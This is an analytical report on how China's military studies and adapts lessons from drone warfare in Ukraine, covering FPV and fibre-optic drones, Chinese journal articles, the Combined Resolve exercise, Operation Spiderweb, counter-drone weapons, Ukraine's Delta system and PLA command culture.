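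Ryan warns that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources. A drone may also be given full credit for destroying a vehicle that a mine had already immobilized. Drones' share of the damage also partly reflects Ukraine's circumstances because, as OSW notes, they often made up for a shortage of artillery shells. The PLA would presumably have plenty of shells at first, so it might do the same damage with a smaller share from drones.

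Drones also cannot hold ground. According to Ryan, nearly every Ukrainian brigade has one or two drone battalions but still keeps three to five infantry battalions.

### Getting past the jammers

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. The command link is weakest in the last seconds of an attack, because a radio signal fades with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power on the target vehicle is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger at the drone than the pilot's. The drone is also dropping towards the ground, where trees and hills can block the pilot's signal.

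Machine vision gets round this by automating the last part of the flight. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers to keep it centred until impact. A human still has to find the target, and the software can lose it in smoke or lock on to a similar object.

A fibre-optic cable replaces both radio links, so the enemy also has no transmission to trace. Ryan adds that the picture is sharper, which makes these drones useful for spotting targets as well as attacking them. He says Russia used them first, and in October 2025 he thought it was still ahead. However, the spool adds weight that could otherwise go to explosives, and the cable can snag or break.

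A third approach, attacking the pilots, works against every kind of piloted drone. Russia's specialised Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone control posts, which Russian commanders regard as the centre of Ukraine's strength at the front.

### Chinese articles from 2022 to 2024

Chinese authors at first focused mainly on drones as scouts. Cheung and McReynolds compared Chinese studies from 2022–23 with those from 2024–25 and found that the earlier ones concentrated on reconnaissance, limited strikes and drones working alone. FPV drones became prominent in the later studies.

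Some early articles described the war in Ukraine as part of a trend already visible in other conflicts. A 2022 article in the journal *Space Exploration*, which Ditter surveys, traced the use of small drones to find and pin down targets back to 2018, when the Islamic State attacked a Russian base in Syria with 13 drones. Also in 2022, Xinhua wrote that combat was shifting from large drones such as the Reaper to smaller ones, citing both Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

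The most specific advice came in 2023, in *Defense Science and Technology Industry*, the journal of China's defence-industry regulator. The article is probably Zhang Wenchang's "Thoughts on the Use of UAVs in the Russia-Ukraine Conflict", which Cheung and McReynolds cite from that journal and year. It called drones indispensable to both armies but listed four weaknesses that the war had exposed:

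1. Drones had little protection of their own, such as jammers, so larger tactical models were easy to attack.
2. Armies found it hard to fit new drones, especially small and medium ones, into their existing combat systems.
3. Russian drones lagged behind those of countries such as the United States. Russia had no high-altitude, long-endurance scouts, its other drones flew too low, and its attack drones carried too little.
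4. Russian air defences were not ready for Ukraine's growing drone attacks.

Only the first two are weaknesses of drones in general. The third compares Russia's drones with American ones like the Reaper and Triton, and later events undermined it, since low-flying drones with small warheads went on to cause most of the casualties. The fourth is really a strength, because it means drones were getting past the defences.

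The author then made five recommendations for the PLA. It should hold regular drills in drone attack and defence, and find new ways to train crewed and uncrewed units together. It should also study how to use drones, including in swarms and against jamming, examine its shortcomings in communications and in combining intelligence from different sources, and make drones a larger part of joint operations.

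Most of these recommendations follow from the four weaknesses. Joint training and drills make sense if drones are hard to fit into an army and its air defences aren't ready for them. The advice on swarms doesn't follow from any of the weaknesses, and the PLA's scientists had been calling for faster work on swarms since at least 2021. In this article at least, the war seems to have added the drills and the concern about jamming to an existing swarm programme.

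The author also thought that drones needed little or no operator training. That may be true of a camera quadcopter that holds its position by itself, but it describes FPV flying poorly and may have led some readers to underestimate how long it takes to build a drone force.

Two other articles from 2023 came closer to describing the war as it later developed. The first, in *Small Arms*, which is published by the state weapons maker NORINCO, called Ukraine "the perfect testing ground for new weapons" and attributed Ukrainian success against Russian infantry mainly to large numbers of small scouts and modified attack drones. It judged Russia's REX-1, a gun-shaped jammer, the most successful new anti-drone weapon. The REX-1 can block mobile phone networks and satellite navigation signals, including those of China's Beidou system, but it would be useless against a fibre-optic drone steered by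 camera. The second article, in the aerospace journal *Tactical Missile Technology*, highlighted how satellite images were used to supply targets for attack drones.

In 2024 Chinese journals published articles on FPV drones. Wang Yue wrote in *Tank and Armored Vehicle* about racing drones as anti-tank weapons. Li Xinghua and six colleagues analysed the whole kill chain in *Command Control & Simulation*. Theirs was one of several studies that found drones had shortened the time between spotting a target and hitting it. In November PLA Daily reported on a Russian fibre-optic drone that had destroyed an American-made Abrams tank in Russia's Kursk region. Engineers at an institute in Shanghai wanted future Chinese drones to be stealthier and better protected against electronic attack.

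The war may well have added FPV drones to Chinese thinking. The swarm tests of 2020 and 2021 used fixed-wing drones launched from trucks, and Chinese authors connect FPV drones to particular fights in Ukraine and Kursk. But these authors study wars rather than plan them, and the March 2026 PLA Daily commentary on the costs of unmanned war suggests that some in the PLA remain unimpressed by cheap drones.

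The same studies seem to have drawn a much less reliable lesson about swarms. Cheung and McReynolds report that by 2024–25 Chinese experts believed combat had validated swarm tactics, and cited the Shahed as the example. But Shaheds fly preset routes, so their attacks don't test swarm tactics. If Chinese planners accept the Shahed as proof, they may be more confident in swarms than the war justifies.

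### PLA Daily on Combined Resolve

In the spring of 2026, about 3,500 American troops, mostly from an armoured brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division, took part in the US Army exercise Combined Resolve 26-07 at Hohenfels, in Bavaria, according to Gökmen (2026), in *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise*. Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone regiment, helped the opposing side. Ukrainian scouts quickly spotted the dust that the heavy vehicles kicked up, and attack drones followed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*.

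On 2 November, PLA Daily covered the exercise in *乌军无人作战经验加速向多国扩散* (2026), an article by Wang Dongyang of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute. Wang writes that Ukrainian drones caused about 70 percent of the brigade's losses early in the exercise, and less than 30 percent after the Americans changed how they operated. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, the first figure comes from an article in the US Army journal *Military Review* by the brigade's commander, Colonel Michael Ziegelhofer, and six of his officers.

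Wang's 70 percent is a share of losses. The Greek account by Δημητράτος (2026), in *Combined Resolve 26-07*, treats it as the share of the brigade lost in the first 72 hours, which would be about 2,450 of the 3,500 troops. The same account counts just over 750 engagements in ten days, or about 225 in the first three if they were evenly spread. Each engagement would have had to cause about 11 losses on average, so Wang's reading is more plausible. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Ukrainians had "eliminated" the brigade, but a brigade can lose its ability to fight long before it loses 70 percent of its soldiers.

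The drop to under 30 percent is harder to interpret. Suppose the brigade at first suffered 100 losses, 70 of them from drones. If its other losses stayed at 30, drones would have to cause fewer than 13 for their share to fall below 30 percent, a huge improvement. But the share would also fall if tanks and artillery caused more losses. American troops went from defending to attacking on the sixth day, which could easily have increased those losses.

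Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the companies, writes in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened* that the Ukrainians also changed sides, with Nemesis working alongside the Americans in the second half of the exercise. If that was true for the whole brigade, the brigade no longer faced its most dangerous opponents. Wang's article doesn't mention the switch. According to Guancha, the brigade was also using more drones of its own by the end, including those of an experimental drone battalion. With so much changing at once, nobody can say how much of the drop came from better tactics.

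Better tactics surely helped. Watson's company hid its Bradley fighting vehicles under heavy trees, spread them out and drove through steep gullies to avoid the roads that Nemesis was watching. Elsewhere in the brigade, soldiers used their radios less and switched off satellite links and the system that reports each vehicle's position, according to Δημητράτος. They also set up jammers with a range of up to two kilometres, which would not have stopped fibre-optic drones, but tree cover and fewer transmissions make a unit harder to find.

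Watson's troops had the most success when they went after the Nemesis drone crews. Russia's Rubicon units also target drone crews.

The scoring probably overstated the drones' effectiveness. According to NDTV, a drone in such exercises only has to fly over a vehicle, or close enough to it, for an observer to declare the vehicle destroyed. Real drones often miss, fail or hit without destroying the target. Ryan reports that a single armoured vehicle or gun near the front in Ukraine can face dozens of attacks a day, which would hardly be possible if most of them succeeded. The Americans also brought "destroyed" vehicles back into the exercise as fresh units, so the same vehicle could be counted as lost more than once.

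The brigade was not well equipped for this fight either. Gökmen writes that it struggled despite having electronic warfare and counter-drone equipment, while Watson says his company lacked the counter-drone equipment it wanted. Both accounts can be true if the brigade had some equipment but not enough. Other American armoured units reported the same problem that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's heavy units face counter-drone capability gaps* (2026). In DVIDS's *Training to Win at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center*, Ziegelhofer had praised the opposing force for having every capability his troops would expect to meet in a real fight, so heavy losses were partly intended.

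By the end, the brigade had broken through its opponents' lines in two places at once, while their drones were still watching and attacking around the clock. Wang omits the breakthrough, and Guancha reports it under a headline saying that Ukrainian drones destroyed the whole brigade. Watson concludes that armour is not obsolete, because it protected his crews and carried them over difficult ground. He was answering an unflattering newspaper story about his unit, so he had a reason to stress its successes, but the breakthrough supports him. Complacency is a risk on this side too. Andreasen (2026), who has lived in Kyiv, writes in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan* that the US Army would struggle in a war like Ukraine's, and warns against dismissing its lessons.

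Wang's description of Ukrainian methods is more reliable than the comparison of losses. Wang describes scout drones finding the target and attack drones following, while other drones relay the radio signal to extend its range. Crews move immediately after launch to avoid a counter-attack. Drones also pass target locations to the artillery and check the results. Wang mentions fibre-optic control and automatic guidance in the last stage of flight as answers to jamming, and presents swarms as Ukraine's next step rather than something it already has, which is more accurate than the earlier Chinese claim that Shaheds had validated swarms.

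A glossary beside the article defines a "death zone" that usually extends ten to twenty kilometres in front of the defenders' line, somewhat shallower than the kill zone Ukrainian commanders described in 2026. It also defines a "drone line", in which networked drones along the front keep watch in rotation and replace one another. Ukraine's programme of that name mainly organises and funds units of human pilots. The Chinese definition seems closer to the swarms that the PLA wants.

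Unlike the 2023 article, Wang's article contains no recommendations for China. Wang ends by warning that the spread of drones could intensify military competition and raise the risk of regional conflict. The article shows that a researcher at the PLA's top institute has studied the Ukrainian method closely, but not that any Chinese unit has copied it.

### What PLA units practise

Chinese state television has shown soldiers training with FPV drones since 2024. In one broadcast, they flew drones armed with grenades and artillery rounds and launched some through the roof hatches of moving combat vehicles, according to Army Recognition's *China's Army Adopts Advanced FPV Drone Tactics*. This would let a crew attack without leaving its armour, which could save lives in a kill zone.

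The broadcast is good evidence that some PLA soldiers have flown such drones, but much weaker evidence about the army as a whole. A television crew needs only a few drones and a few good pilots, and can leave out the flights that fail. Viewers can't tell whether anyone was jamming the signal or whether the unit could replace its drones after a day of fighting. Army Recognition supports its larger claim of a "massive production effort" with the still unconfirmed order for nearly a million drones.

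Evidence that the PLA had fielded FPV drones at scale might include a permanent drone battalion in most brigades, as in Ukraine, or a school that trains thousands of FPV pilots a year, or repeated contracts for drones and their warheads. None of these has come to light.

PLA infantry are also learning to defend themselves against drones. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) reported on 13 November that brigades were experimenting with counter-drone measures, and that analysts thought duplicated efforts could hinder progress. This fits the 2023 article's call for regular drills, but the article may not have prompted them, since any army that had watched the war would want such drills.

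If brigades are still experimenting, the PLA probably hasn't settled on standard equipment or methods. Several brigades may be solving the same problem separately, and the others may never learn what worked for one of them. Some duplication is useful at this stage because nobody knows yet which net, jammer or shotgun drill will work best. It becomes expensive when the army has to buy spare parts and train soldiers for dozens of solutions.

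Ryan thinks Russia had moved slightly ahead in drone warfare by October 2025, partly because its units had become better at sharing lessons and it built only a few drone models, while Ukraine was using dozens or even hundreds. Wang reports that Ukraine's defence ministry approved another 413 drone systems in the first half of 2026, and takes this as a sign of how fast Ukraine updates its technology. The new systems also give Ukrainian soldiers more types to learn and repair.

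Cost is another reason for the PLA to choose its counter-drone equipment carefully. According to Cheung and McReynolds, the Chinese aerospace expert Wang Ya'nan said in March 2025 that traditional defences often cost hundreds of times as much as the drones they were meant to stop. Researchers at the engineering university of China's paramilitary police have proposed layering radar, jammers, lasers and microwave weapons. An infantry company can't carry most of that equipment, but it can spread out, hide under trees and stay off the radio, as Watson's company did. A brigade can practise these tactics without waiting for new equipment.

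## Operation Spiderweb and how fast the PLA learns

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Hired drivers took the cabins close to the bases, apparently without knowing what was inside. The roofs opened by remote control, and distant pilots steered the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. One of the five target bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from the front.

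Accounts of the damage differ widely. Joseph Hanacek and Josh Richards write in *Drones/Unmanned*, a collection of articles from the naval affairs site CIMSEC, that hundreds of drones took part and that Russia lost more than a third of its nuclear-capable bombers. Both figures are probably too high. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, or 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials thought about 20 aircraft had been hit and 10 destroyed. If 41 aircraft were 34 percent, the 10 destroyed would be about 8 percent. That was still a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that burned. At $1,000 each, 117 drones would cost about as much as two Shaheds, not counting the trucks and the long preparation.

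Any army with many bases has reason to worry about such a raid. Air defences mostly watch for aircraft and missiles coming from abroad, but a drone that takes off five kilometres from a runway and flies at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in three minutes. Guards can't search every truck that passes a base. China has millions of registered drones, so seeing one near a base would prove little, and an attacker could buy more inside the country. Chinese media were still interested a year later, in June 2026, when the state portal China.com.cn published an article tagged "Spiderweb", with the phrase "modern Trojan horse" in its title.

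### The drill in October 2025

About four and a half months after Operation Spiderweb, a PLA brigade practised fighting off a drone attack that involved more than 20 drone operators. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) link this drill to Spiderweb and treat it as the fastest case they found of the PLA acting on a lesson from the war. Lilly Min-Chen Lee works with a Taiwanese institute that studies democracy and technology, and Kateryna Bondar is a senior fellow at CSIS, which published their study on 7 October 2026.

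The connection between the drill and Spiderweb is their own inference. State television's report on the drill did not mention Ukraine, according to Gabriel Dominguez (2026) in the South China Morning Post. The omission may have been diplomatic, because Russia is China's partner and Spiderweb humiliated Russia. But the drill might also have happened even without the raid.

The PLA was already training against drones before the drill. *China Accelerates Modernization by Applying Lessons From Russia-Ukraine War* (2025), a US Army assessment finished a month earlier, names several units that had done so. A support brigade of the 82nd Group Army had practised protecting itself from reconnaissance drones and satellites. Chinese television had covered that exercise by early May 2025, before Spiderweb. Another support brigade had jammed simulated enemy drones during a round-the-clock exercise. If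 some PLA unit holds a counter-drone drill every month or two, one will follow any event in Ukraine within a few months.

The drill is better evidence that the PLA learned from Spiderweb if the attackers started from hiding places close to their target, because that was the new part of the raid. Militarnyi's summary of the study, *CSIS* (2026), describes the Chinese as practising against "similar infiltrations". If that description is accurate, the drill comes closer than the million-drone order or the CS-200 to showing that a particular event in Ukraine changed what the PLA does. The evidence still doesn't include a Chinese officer or planner naming the raid as the reason for the drill.

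### Four months to describe, a year to adopt

Lee and Bondar examined more than 90 Chinese-language texts from July 2022 to August 2026. The texts came from 45 outlets, ranging from the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, to journals published by China's missile, shipbuilding and aircraft corporations. Lee and Bondar followed five innovations: attacks by sea drones (uncrewed explosive boats), fibre-optic FPV drones, FPV drones that intercept other drones, raids like Spiderweb, and the organisation of drone units.

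For each tactic, they looked for when it was first used in combat, when Chinese analysts first wrote about it, and when related PLA training or equipment first appeared in public. Chinese analysts usually described a new tactic within four months. Changes in training, equipment or organisation usually took a year or more.

The four-month interval is weak evidence that the PLA learns fast, because news of a new weapon reaches Beijing the same day and a journal article can easily take that long to write and publish. The second interval is more informative, because a drill or a weapon costs money and someone has to approve it.

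The navy took far longer than the brigade. A Ukrainian sea drone washed ashore near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, in September 2022, and the navy held its first known drill against sea drones 35 months later, in August 2025. A group of frigates from the Eastern Theater Command practiced live firing at sea drones in April 2026, according to Dominguez.

The 35-month count starts from a drone that had not yet sunk anything. In the 2025 drill, sea drones chased missile boats, which is how Ukraine sank the Russian missile boat Ivanovets at the start of February 2024. Counting from that sinking, the navy took 18 months. That is still four times as long as the brigade took after Spiderweb, but a brigade can rehearse against quadcopters with equipment it already owns, while a navy needs fast target boats, a stretch of sea and guns that can hit something small and low in the water.

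Public reports also give rough dates for the other three innovations:

- **Fibre-optic drones.** Russia was using them in its Kursk region by August 2024, and PLA Daily described one there in November, about three months later. Counting from the first examples that Ukraine found that spring, the gap would be about eight months. Militarnyi reports that the PLA has since brought such drones into its exercises, so adoption took at most two and a half years.
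- **Interceptor drones.** Ukrainian pilots were ramming Russian scout drones with FPV drones in 2024. In early 2026 the Chinese camera maker Ubeesky was still developing its interceptor, which was a commercial product and not a PLA weapon.
- **Drone units.** Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024. More than two years later, there is no public sign of a permanent drone battalion in most PLA brigades.

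Ukraine takes 60 to 90 days to develop a new weapon system, according to Alessandro Arduino, an associate fellow at RUSI quoted by InternetUA, while Western countries take three to 15 years. At that rate, Ukraine could go through four to six rounds of changes in the year the PLA took to turn one observation into a drill. The PLA was fast by Western standards, but the comparison is skewed in its favor because it sets a drill against a finished weapon.

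Buzzard asks whether the United States and its allies are learning fast enough to stay ahead of their adversaries, so doubts about speed apply to them as well as to China. But American officers have been able to visit Ukrainian front-line units and factories, while most Chinese analysts have had to work from published accounts.

### Biases in the public sources

The dates on which training or equipment becomes public could make the PLA seem to learn more slowly or more quickly than it does. A unit may have practised in secret long before it was filmed, in which case the PLA learned faster than Lee and Bondar's dates suggest. But a televised drill may also be the only one held. The brigade exercise of October 2025 proves only that one brigade rehearsed once, and the lesson may never have reached the rest of the army.

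Ninety texts over 50 months is fewer than two a month, from a country with a very large military press, so the earliest article in the sample may not be the earliest one written. The true gap between a new tactic and its first Chinese description is therefore probably shorter than four months. All five innovations were also prominent successes, and a study of minor ones might have shown how much the PLA ignores.

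Lee and Bondar found that many Chinese authors study the war from the perspective of the side under attack. Designers of air defences and harbour barriers treat Ukraine's strikes on Russian ships, ports and airfields as a preview of what an enemy might do to China. Lessons about defence also led to new equipment fastest.

This finding is plausible because China has a long coast, big ports and many air bases, and Ukraine has shown how much damage a weaker opponent can do to all three. But it may partly reflect what China is willing to publish. China has reason to publicise a drill in which soldiers protect a base, but it would keep a plan to smuggle drones into another country secret. Missile corporations also sell air defences, so their journals are likely to focus on incoming threats. Chinese authors also write about attack. Dominguez reports that the PLA is studying how drones can support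 an offensive and how cheap ones can do disproportionate damage to concentrated forces.

Bigger claims about the war's influence are harder to test. Defense One (2024) reported that the war shaped the PLA's April 2024 reorganisation, which split its Strategic Support Force into separate forces for space, cyberspace and information networks. The war may have contributed, but a reform of that size has many causes. The order of events is clearer for electronic warfare, where the US Army assessment concludes that the PLA was already building up its jamming forces before 2022 and that the war in Ukraine reinforced this priority.

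### Lasers and microwaves

Chinese companies have responded to the drone threat with a wide range of products. The Cipher Brief counts more than 3,000 Chinese manufacturers of anti-drone equipment, though many may be small firms selling simple jammers. The government issued 87 procurement notices for counter-drone technology in 2022, 122 in 2023 and 205 in 2024. This increase came before Spiderweb, so the raid didn't cause it. The wider war may have, but without a figure for 2021 it is unclear whether the growth began with the invasion.

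The industry's most prominent products include lasers and high-powered microwave weapons, which it displays at arms shows. A laser heats one spot on a drone until the casing, battery or motor fails. It needs a clear line of sight, so fog and smoke weaken it, and it has to hold its beam on one drone at a time. A laser with a range of two kilometres would have 72 seconds to hit a drone flying straight at it at 100 kilometres an hour. If it needed five seconds per target, including the time to aim, it could destroy about 14 drones that arrived together, and a fifteenth would probably get through.

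A microwave weapon sends out a broad pulse of radio energy that drives currents through a drone's circuits and can burn them out. It can disable several drones at once, which makes it the more promising weapon against a swarm. It also works on fibre-optic drones, because they still carry electronics. However, the effect fades quickly with distance, and the pulse can harm friendly equipment, which would be a problem on an airfield full of parked aircraft.

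Lasers and microwave weapons use only electricity, so each shot costs very little, unlike a $4 million missile. They suit air bases, which have a steady power supply and don't have to move. Spiderweb made the need for such defences obvious, and Militarnyi describes the ones now on show as products of lessons from Ukraine. The war has probably increased demand for them and may have changed their design, but a Chinese missile company had already exhibited the LW-30, a truck-mounted anti-drone laser, at the Zhuhai air show in 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion.

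Neither weapon would be enough by itself. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that China was investing in "layered defenses" because it had realised that different drones, and eventually swarms, require different countermeasures. Cheung and McReynolds's study includes a picture of a system for managing several anti-drone weapons together, which was exhibited at the Zhuhai show in November 2024. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, likewise finds that Chinese analysts stress defences against swarms and expect integrating systems to matter more than any single weapon. This makes sense for a base with three minutes' warning, since a laser is useless without targeting information.

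### Teaching the lessons

The PLA is also changing what it teaches its officers and engineers. Dominguez reports that it set up a faculty of unmanned and intelligent engineering at its Army Engineering University on 30 September 2026. Lee and Bondar list several other new universities and courses that focus on drones and their design.

A new faculty shows commitment because it needs staff, buildings and a budget for years. But if it offers ordinary four-year degrees, its first graduates won't reach their units until about 2030. By then, many of the drones and jammers that prompted the course will be obsolete, so students will benefit most from learning to redesign equipment quickly. Short courses for serving soldiers would spread particular tactics sooner.

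Units can learn faster from exercises, as long as they admit what went wrong. The PLA's 85th combined-arms brigade did badly in a 2024 exercise because its different arms did not work well together. According to the US Army assessment, the reviewers traced the problem to training that had concentrated on battalion commanders and above. The brigade switched to smaller, more frequent exercises for squads and platoons, and later exercises went noticeably better.

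Some PLA exercises already look like the fighting in Ukraine. In the spring of 2025, an artillery unit of the 121st Air Assault Brigade used its own drones to find targets and sent the positions directly to the officers directing the guns, skipping the usual request for fire. The drones then checked the damage so the guns could hit whatever was left. Ukrainian units do the same, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the brigade learned this from Ukraine, since armies all over the world have been trying to shorten this process for decades.

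The hardest part for an army at peace is testing such ideas against an opponent trying to defeat them, which Lee and Bondar see as the PLA's larger problem. Its infantry brigades already drill against drones, but no mock enemy jams, adapts and kills as persistently as a real one. Militarnyi cites centralised command as another limit, and DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily share this concern.

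### How much Russia teaches directly

Russia could give the PLA some of the experience it lacks. In autumn 2026, Russia held an exercise called Tsentr-2026 in the Chelyabinsk region, near the Urals. More than 47,000 troops from eight countries took part, according to InternetUA's summary of a report in the British newspaper The Telegraph. Russia's defence ministry said the exercise used over 500 drones, including the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5, and more than 50 robotic systems. Chinese state media described drone swarms passing targets to ground troops while other drones, attack helicopters and robotic vehicles struck mock defensive positions.

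InternetUA's headline states that Russia is teaching China to use jet-powered drones, but the article offers thin evidence, mainly the exercise itself and the views of Arduino, who thinks Russia wants to share what it has learned about drones, remote combat, trench assaults and underground fighting. Chinese soldiers at the exercise could have watched a Geran-4 take off without learning how to plan an attack with one. The article doesn't show that they handled the drones, attended a course or received Russian data on which attacks succeed.

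The exercise may still have been useful to the PLA. Arduino describes earlier joint exercises under the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia, as much more tightly scripted. Troops learn little from a scripted exercise because they know what will happen next. If Tsentr-2026 left more to the participants, Chinese officers may have seen how Russian units handle surprises, which is hard to learn from an article. But even 500 drones are few compared with the more than 6,400 long-range drones Russia launched at Ukraine in November, or over 200 a day.

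Other claims of direct teaching are equally short on detail. Defense One wrote in 2024 that Russia had "reportedly" passed on tactical insights. Ryan told CEPA that Russia had formed a "learning community" with China, Iran, North Korea and possibly others, and that China was already testing advanced fibre-optic drones. In April 2025 Reuters quoted a former Western intelligence official who said that Chinese officers had been behind the Russian lines, with Beijing's approval, to draw tactical lessons. That claim is more specific, but it comes from an anonymous source and describes officers observing the war, not being taught by Russia.

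The best-documented contact is between weapons makers, through the work of Chinese specialists at Kupol. They went to help Russia rather than to learn, though they may have learned a good deal there.

Russian advice can also go out of date. In September 2026 Zelensky said Ukraine was shooting down only about 55 percent of the jet-powered drones, which would have made them look excellent to Chinese visitors. In one week of late November, Ukraine reported shooting down 77 percent. Differences between weeks and in counting methods may explain part of the rise. But if most of it is real, the share getting through fell by almost half in about two months, and a PLA that takes a year to adopt a lesson could buy a weapon that Ukraine has already learned to stop.

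## Ukraine's Delta system and the PLA's chain of command

A drone's ability to find a truck in seconds is of little use if its crew then has to wait for permission to attack. Ukraine has shortened the wait with a software system called Delta. In the second half of 2026, writers in the PLA's newspaper argued that armies lose chances to strike because their officers have to ask permission first.

### How Delta works

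Delta is a shared digital map that soldiers can open on a phone, tablet or laptop. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes a command post using it. A drone's video showed a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the coordinates, which marked the soldier's position on the map for every unit in the area to see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to drone teams from two other units.

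The map also draws on radio intercepts, satellite images and fixed cameras. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, soldiers were reporting more than 600,000 enemy objects a month in late 2024. Each entry has a picture and names its source, so another unit can contact whoever reported it. Clicking on a howitzer shows when someone first saw it and which units have already attacked it, so units don't waste drones on wrecks. Commanders can assign strikes on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025), and a separate schedule of drone flights helps units avoid jamming one another.

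A battalion chief of staff told the New York Times that the first artillery round used to come at least 20 minutes after a target's position was reported, and now comes after three to five. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, but only 1.5 to 2.5 kilometres in three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and Delta may not explain all of the improvement, since Ukraine also has far more drones near the front than before.

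A commander, not the software, gives permission to fire, and giving it beforehand saves the most time. Suppose a battalion is responsible for five kilometres of front and has standing permission to attack any Russian vehicle there. Its pilots can strike a truck as soon as they see it. If the truck crosses into the next battalion's area, its marker is already on that battalion's map. Pilots need to make a new request only for a target outside the agreed areas or of a kind nobody has authorised.

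Volunteers began building Delta in 2016, but for years the army largely preferred paper maps and radios. The defence ministry took over Delta in 2023. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* that the defence minister ordered its use at every level of the armed forces in August 2025. Ukrinform reported in November 2026 that Germany was due to become the first foreign country with access.

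A shared map can also make an army more centralised. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* warns that, with better connections, senior commanders may believe they see enough to dictate tactics from above. Ukraine hasn't resolved this problem, and its general Mykhailo Drapatyi is still calling for more delegation and less centralisation, according to a review on the Ukrainian site iPress. If the PLA copied Delta, the effect on centralisation would depend on who held the authority to strike.

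### The PLA Daily series

PLA Daily has published at least four articles since 30 July 2026 on giving front-line commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL, which draws on the South China Morning Post. The first called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". Mission command means giving subordinates an objective and letting them choose how to achieve it. The article said that if scattered units stop receiving orders, they must decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intent.

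On 18 October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin made the more detailed proposal that a front-line unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again once conditions settle. They wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They added that large, fixed command posts are easy to find and hit, and that a unit that already holds authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

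If headquarters has to declare that a threat is sudden, the unit must still wait for headquarters, but a commander who can declare it alone has something close to mission command, at least for a while. A fixed trigger, such as losing contact for ten minutes, would avoid both problems, but an enemy could then change how Chinese units behave by jamming their radios.

The article on Delta followed on 2 November. Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute wrote that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower." They said Ukrainian troops can hit a target without asking permission again if it is in their assigned area and they were authorized beforehand.

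Shi and Zhao would keep strategic and campaign-level operations, which would include any major landing or blockade, under central command, and they say flexibility has "boundaries". The summary published with People's Daily Online's reprint makes centralised, unified command the premise for everything else. The proposal still has substance, because Delta's time savings are mostly in small attacks, and Western armies also leave decisions about major operations to senior command.

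The idea predates the series. According to *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025), from the German research institute SWP, PLA doctrine already prescribed a form of mission command by 2025. In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, Tang describes a February 2025 PLA Daily article that called for front-line commanders to turn a superior's aim into their own list of tasks. Delta probably gave reformers a working example for an argument they were already making. Still, few Chinese authors on drones have tied that argument to a particular Ukrainian system as clearly as Xu and Feng did.

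### Commander, commissar and Party committee

A PLA unit has two leaders, a commander who handles operations and a political commissar who handles ideology and politics. They have equal authority and must agree on major decisions, according to T2COM (2025), a US Army command. A Communist Party committee inside the unit oversees those decisions.

The Party values this arrangement because it makes it harder for a commander to turn a unit against the leadership. In *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) write that the arrangement could lead to disagreement, confusion and slow reactions in war. They also expect the PLA to have trouble with "dynamic targeting", or quickly finding and striking unplanned targets. Delta does this for Ukraine. They deliberately look for Chinese weaknesses, to balance work that mostly covers strengths, and acknowledge that the PLA has improved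 in almost every area.

A PLA commander and commissar could share command without slowing down every strike if they agreed once, before a battle, on which targets their drone crews may attack and where. Delegating in advance might suit the PLA better than trying to speed up each approval. Delegation would be most likely to fail when something unexpected happened, such as a civilian ship entering the area.

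Interference from above may be harder to fix. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a study by the research organisation RAND, warns that micromanagement could leave front-line units with autonomy in name only. The habit may extend to Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission. According to Mast's *The Adaptation Battle*, Xi reportedly gave the order himself to fire missiles into Japan's exclusive economic zone during the 2022 crisis over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

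### Purges and initiative

An officer who acts without asking has to trust superiors to forgive an honest mistake, which is harder in an army whose leaders are often purged. Xi has expelled more than 100 senior military officials since 2022, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*. About 60 percent were on the operational track rather than the political one, so the purges have removed many of the people best placed to turn foreign lessons into Chinese training.

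In January 2026 China announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left two of the commission's seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), the official explanations accused the two generals of corruption and of undermining the system that gives Xi final authority over the military. An officer could reasonably worry that such a broad charge might cover an unauthorised decision that went badly.

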